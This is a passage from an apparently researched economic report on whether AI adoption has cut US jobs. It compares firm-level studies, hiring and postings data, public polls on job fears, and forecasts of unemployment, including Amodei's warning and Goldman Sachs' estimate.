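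This is strong evidence against large job losses at adopting workplaces, but weaker evidence against slower hiring. The data rule out changes in monthly job turnover greater than 0.5% of employment. The average firm in the Copilot study hires the equivalent of about 2% of its technical staff each month, so a one-fifth drop in hiring would be within that limit.

Some workers in the comparison group also used AI. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, 41% of workers had used them at work. If chatbots affect employment even without an employer's encouragement, some of the effect would appear in both groups, and the comparison would miss that part.

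The same would happen if employers stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they had adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes and the wider economy as possible reasons for the decline in early-career jobs. Strict employment protection probably does not explain their results, because hiring and firing costs are about as low in Denmark as in the US.

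### Junior and senior staff

A 2025 study by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum had already suggested that American adopters were relying less on junior staff. Using résumés and job advertisements, they counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies, but senior employment did not. The fall came from slower hiring rather than more departures.

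Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) now uses the same definition of an adopter. In its July edition, adopters' headcount had grown 27% more than other firms' since October 2022. Senior headcount had grown 31% more, and junior headcount 6% more. The shift toward senior staff remains, but junior employment now looks stronger at adopters than at other firms.

Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, acknowledges that adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI. Its definition of an adopter also favors growing companies, since a firm that advertises a new specialist job is trying to hire. The definition misses firms that buy chatbots for everyone without recruiting a specialist, and it includes some firms whose new specialist has not yet put any AI into use.

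Revelio Labs describes its headcount results as broadly similar to those based on Ramp's spending data, but at heavy spenders this is true only of total employment, not of the mix of staff. The entry-level share of employment rose by 1.1 percentage points at heavy spenders and fell by 0.5 points at the other adopters, which were much larger on average. The shift toward experienced staff may therefore occur mainly at established companies, while small, fast-growing ones hire both junior and experienced staff.

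### Job advertisements

Indeed data reported by Axios show that entry-level postings fell while senior ones rose, which fits the shift toward experienced workers. But the data cover employers in general, so they can't show whether companies using AI are causing that shift.

In the Copilot study, firms that advertised technical jobs had 14% fewer postings a year after their contract review than firms still waiting for a review. Vacancies stayed open for about as long as before, so the firms seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find the right ones.

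Another comparison of adopters and non-adopters found the opposite. According to State of AI, a website that summarizes research, a study by Liu and Webber combined Census Bureau data on AI use with job advertisements from 65,000 sources. It found that job postings did not fall after firms adopted AI, and rose slightly in the near term. The study matched adopters with other firms, which helps only if the matching accounts for why some firms chose AI. The contract reviews deal with that problem more convincingly, but only for one product and one kind of worker.

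Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* that Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker analyzed third-quarter earnings commentary from nearly all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Those that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply that year. Walker found no relationship between AI exposure and employment in the economy as a whole.

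Talking about AI is a poor measure of using it, and these companies may have had other reasons to hire less. Walker found that companies that often discussed tariffs had also cut openings disproportionately. Some of these companies said they would offset higher costs by hiring less or by investing in AI. At such a company, tariffs would have caused both the talk of AI and the drop in openings.

The gap in job postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI also moves too quickly to be a steady measure of AI's effect. In July 2026, Revelio Labs put postings in the most exposed occupations 40% behind those in the least exposed, and by September it put the gap at 29%. AI was hardly becoming less capable, so changes in demand unrelated to AI, or noise in the data, must account for much of the change. Postings per hire have also risen for six years, which makes a posting a weaker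 sign that someone will get a job.

### Why the results differ

The main studies disagree less about layoffs than about growth. None of them finds that adopters grew by dismissing fewer people or shrank by dismissing more:

| Source | What counts as adoption | Coverage | Employment at adopters | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Buying Copilot licenses | 5,414 multinationals, to June 2025 | No detectable change in technical staff after a year | Slower hiring, mainly of junior coders |
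| Kharazian and colleagues | Spending at least $100 a month on AI | 21,559 US firms, to February 2026 | Up 10% at heavy spenders, no change at others | Not measured |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encouraging chatbot use | 7,000 Danish workplaces, to December 2024 | No detectable change | Neither layoffs nor slower hiring |
| Revelio Labs | Advertising for AI integrators | US firms, to mid-2026 | Up 27% relative to others | Not reported |

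Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as adoption. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 18% of firms in Census Bureau data had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. The Census figure rises to 32% when larger employers are given more weight, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. A firm where a few people use a chatbot and one that has rebuilt its software department around AI could both count as adopters, but there is no reason to expect the same effect on jobs at both.

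All these comparisons can also mislead when one firm's use of AI affects jobs at another. Suppose two competitors each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110, while its rival shrinks to 85. The adopter now employs 25 more people than its rival, but together they employ five fewer than before. Conversely, a junior programmer turned away by an adopter may find work at a smaller firm, so a fall in hiring at adopters need not reduce total employment.

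The evidence on large employers, which matter most for the Challenger count, is mixed. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, a 2026 study of large US companies, found no large-scale fall in headcount through 2025, and only a weak link between AI use and headcount outside technology. But in a Gallup survey, 33% of employees at AI-adopting organizations with at least 10,000 staff reported that their workforce was shrinking, and 30% that it was growing. At organizations of that size without AI, the figures were 23% and 36%.

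The Gallup comparison doesn't adjust for industry or earlier growth, so overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic could explain part of the difference. Still, it suggests that results from start-ups, or even from the average multinational, may not apply to the few giant employers whose announcements dominate the count.

The tools have also changed since the more careful studies collected their data. In the period Raymond and Dillon studied, Copilot mainly completed code and answered programmers' questions. The best models' score on SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes real software problems, rose from under 5% in 2023 to nearly 80% by early 2026. Newer systems can carry out a series of programming tasks by themselves. This could reduce demand for experienced engineers too, or increase it by making much more software worth building.

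## What the public fears and forecasters expect

The best studies of firms use data that end in 2025 or early 2026, and AI has improved since then. Polls and forecasts are about what people expect, so they can't show what AI has already done to jobs. But they explain the "AI fears" in the CBS headline, and some forecasts are precise enough to check against the data.

### Fear for the country's jobs

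Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. Another 10% expected little difference, and 14% were not sure (Pew Research Center, 2026).

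Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The two polls may agree more closely than they seem to, because Pew's figure would be about 83% if it excluded people who were not sure.

Young adults' views have changed fastest. In Gallup's poll, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. That fits the payroll evidence that employment in occupations exposed to AI has weakened most for young workers. But people aged 45 to 59 were even more pessimistic, at 84%, though experienced workers show no comparable loss of employment. Many people must be judging from the news, or from what they expect AI to do later, rather than from what has happened to workers like them.

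People also distinguish between economic growth and jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October. Those who thought AI would speed up growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but those who thought it would create more jobs were outnumbered by 30.4 points. Growth without more jobs is a fair description of the US economy in 2026, whether or not AI is the cause.

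Jobs are also a rare point of agreement between the parties. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten said protecting US workers should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI, and the shares were similar among Democrats and Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

### Fear for one's own job

Fewer people fear for their own job, though the share depends heavily on the question asked. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers in Gallup's August 2026 poll worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The share was 13% in 2017, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. It puts the latest share at 34% among people aged 18 to 44 and 19% among older ones. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults,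 not all of whom have jobs, so the age figures are rough.

In the same poll, 24% feared being laid off, about as many as feared obsolescence, while 33% feared a cut in their benefits.

A much larger Gallup survey in February asked employees how likely technology was to eliminate their job within five years. About 18% thought it likely, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) gives the sample as 23,717 employees. Two June polls found far more concern, one reported in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) and the other in The Center Square's *Poll*.

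| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February | 23,717 employees | Is technology likely to eliminate your job within five years? | 18% |
| Gallup, August | Workers among 1,200 adults | Do you worry that technology will make your job obsolete? | 27% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | 4,531 adults | Do you worry that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work? | 53% |
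| The Center Square, June | 2,585 registered voters | Are you at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace your job? | 70% |

The questions are paraphrased. Much of the range in results comes from differences in what the questions cover. A question about a whole household can produce a much higher figure than one about a single worker, even if no one is more worried. For example, if each worker had a 27% chance of being worried, independently of anyone else, at least one person would be worried in 47% of two-worker households (1 − 0.73²). "Somewhat concerned" also includes people who think the risk is small. The 18% figure is the most useful for comparison with layoffs because it comes from a question about likelihood that specifies a date.

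If those 18% were all correct, about 29 million of the country's 160 million payroll jobs would disappear by early 2031, or roughly 480,000 a month. Employers attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reassure people. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who use it a few times a month or year. Heavy users may have a better idea of what AI can do, or they may work in the jobs where it can do the most. Among employees with well-organized management, however, anxiety did not rise with use.

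In an August survey of young adults that Berkowitz cites, more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. That doesn't have to mean AI has caused many more layoffs than the small number employers attribute to it. Employers attributed about 185,000 cuts to AI from 2023 through July, or one for every 1,850 people in the country. If everyone knows 500 people and the losses are spread evenly, about 24% of people would know at least one person who lost a job this way. These assumptions are crude, and people who lose a job often can't tell whether AI was the reason.

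### The expected chance of losing a job and finding another

The New York Fed's monthly Survey of Consumer Expectations asks about 1,300 household heads for probabilities, which can be compared with official records. Participants stay in the panel for up to a year. The figures below are averages of their answers, from the New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026) and its release for February, Connect Money's *Workers Feel Secure in Current Jobs but Less Confident*, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026) and *U.S. Household Inflation Expectations Cool as Perceived Job-Loss Risk Rises* (2026).

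| Month of 2026 | Chance of losing your job within a year | Chance of finding another within three months | Chance that US unemployment will be higher in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 13.8% | 44.0% | 39.9% |
| August | 13.8% | 45.4% | 44.4% |
| October | 13.9% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| November | 15.4% | 46.6% | 41.8% |

At the official layoff rate of about 1% a month, a worker with average risk has roughly an 11% chance of being laid off at least once in a year (1 − 0.99¹²). People's estimate of 14% or 15% is far from panicked, but it is a little high, especially since layoffs are concentrated among new hires and in industries such as construction.

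People are about as pessimistic about finding work. In January 2026, 25% of unemployed people found a job. At that monthly rate, someone would have a 58% chance of finding one within three months (1 − 0.75³). The panel estimated 44% to 47%. Some of the gap may arise because people are thinking of a job as good as their current one, while the official figure counts any job.

Worries about losing a job and about finding one differ more in their trends than in their levels. Through October, the expected chance of losing a job was at or below its recent average, while the expected chance of finding one was close to the record low set in December 2025, in a series that began in 2013. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that 48% of the 5,062 adults Pew surveyed in early October 2026 were very concerned that people who want to work can't find jobs. That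 was up from 27% in July 2022 and the highest share since Pew began asking. Public worry therefore fits the weakness in hiring better than it fits layoffs.

Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may already be shaking confidence in the labor market. It probably contributes, but the evidence points to other causes as well. The largest jump in Pew's series, from 31% to 40%, came between January and September 2024, when employers were attributing very few job cuts to AI. Two later drops in confidence were largest among less educated people, who on the whole are not the workers most exposed to AI. When the expected chance of finding a job fell to a then-record low of 44.9% in August 2025, the drop was steepest among people with at most a high school education, according to Fox Business' *Americans hit record low confidence in finding new jobs*. People without a college degree also accounted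 for the October 2026 rise in the expected chance of higher unemployment, which reached its highest level since April 2020.

In November people's expected chance of losing their job jumped to its highest since March 2025, although the month ended with the fewest unemployment claims since 1969. The jump is one reading from a small panel. Expectations for national unemployment improved sharply in the same month. The two measures also moved in opposite directions in August. Politics may explain part of the improvement in November. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*, notes that the October survey took place just before midterm elections that gave Democrats control of Congress. Democrats are the more worried party in Reuters' poll.

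### Amodei's warning

The best-known forecast of mass job losses comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

With a labor force of about 169 million, an unemployment rate of 10% to 20% would mean 10 to 27 million more unemployed people than in November 2026. To reach that range by May 2030, when the five years end, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by roughly 250,000 to 660,000 a month.

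Must layoffs soar for this to happen? In the flow model, unemployment can rise because more people lose jobs or because fewer find them:

| Unemployment rate | Monthly job losses needed if 24% of the unemployed find work | Monthly job finding needed if 1% of workers lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 24% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 9% |
| 20% | 6% | 4% |

Unemployment could reach Amodei's lower figure without any rise in layoffs if the share of unemployed people who find work each month fell from 24% to 9%. A low count of job cuts is therefore weaker evidence against his warning than it seems. The unemployment rate is a better test because it would rise whether layoffs rose or fewer unemployed people found work, unless those who couldn't find work stopped looking.

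Unemployment has not risen so far. It was close to 4% in May 2026, the earliest date in his range, so the fastest version of the warning was wrong. The later dates have not yet passed, and he said only that the rise could happen. In the ADP records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations has fallen by about 11% since 2022. He predicted a fall in entry-level jobs, but this one is far smaller than the half he warned of.

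### Forecasts of little net loss

Goldman Sachs economists estimated in August 2025 that AI would displace 6% to 7% of US workers over about ten years, and that unemployment would be about half a percentage point higher while they looked for new jobs. Spread evenly, that is 80,000 to 93,000 displaced workers a month. If all of them were laid off, monthly layoffs would rise by 5% or 6%. Layoffs normally vary by that much from month to month, so layoff data can't yet show whether Goldman's forecast is right or AI has no effect.

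The Bureau of Labor Statistics, also in August 2025, projected that employment would grow by 5.2 million between 2024 and 2034, or about 43,000 jobs a month. Growth from the start of 2025 to November 2026 was close to that pace, averaging a little under 40,000 jobs a month. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, since immigration and aging could have produced the same result.

Federal Reserve officials did not expect a sharp rise in unemployment either. In December 2025, their median projection was for a rate of 4.4% at the end of 2026 and 4.2% at the end of 2027. The November rate was lower, at 4.0%. Derby also reported that officials were widely expected to raise interest rates in early December 2026, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought mass unemployment was close.

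Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is more optimistic still. He argued in June 2026 that there was no evidence of AI killing jobs and that it was creating them. "No evidence" is too strong given the payroll studies of young workers, although those studies are consistent with little or no net loss overall. Executives in the four-country survey expect something in between, a 0.7% reduction in jobs over three years. In the US, that would be about 1.1 million jobs by the end of 2028, a reduction small enough to achieve through attrition.

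These forecasts assume that AI takes over individual tasks, while employers pay people to do whole jobs. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that companies would find it profitable to automate only about 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years. Many more tasks were exposed to AI, but adopting it takes money and time. He based his estimate on AI's early costs and capabilities, so it may now be too low.

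Cheaper output can also raise demand. Suppose an agency has 100 staff and AI lets each produce 25% more. The agency then needs 88 people if its customers buy 10% more, 100 if they buy 25% more, and 112 if they buy 40% more. Bank tellers are the standard example. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers grew for decades. Teller numbers later fell as customers moved to online banking.

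Amodei answers that AI differs from a cash machine in its breadth and speed. A displaced clerk could once move to work that machines couldn't do, but a system that improves at most office tasks at once may take over the new work too. This is the strongest argument for expecting AI to affect jobs differently from earlier technologies, but it depends on AI becoming good at nearly everything in a job, including the parts that now keep people employed, and on companies reorganizing quickly enough to use it.

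### Whether the effects are only delayed

Companies may also wait until a recession to replace workers with AI. While sales are good, replacing staff is disruptive and bad for morale, and mistakes lose customers. In a slump there is less business to lose, and managers have to cut anyway. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that nearly all US losses of routine jobs, such as clerical and machine-operating work, since the 1980s occurred in recessions. If AI follows the same pattern, low layoffs during an expansion would be normal, and much of the effect would arrive suddenly in a recession.

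In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared recoveries in 17 countries and found that, outside the US, industries with many routine jobs had not become slower to bring workers back. Those countries had access to the same technology, so something particular to the US may explain Jaimovich and Siu's result.

The delay argument also needs a date by which layoffs should rise, because without one, low layoffs could never count against it. The economy was still growing in late 2026, so the data did not yet show what companies do in a slump. But companies can reduce hiring without a recession, and the Copilot study and the New York Fed's survey of firms both found some adjustment in hiring already. This suggests that at least part of AI's effect is arriving gradually. A recession would show whether employers had been delaying the rest.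 If they had, layoffs should rise most in the occupations where companies already use AI heavily, and hiring there should stay low after sales recover.
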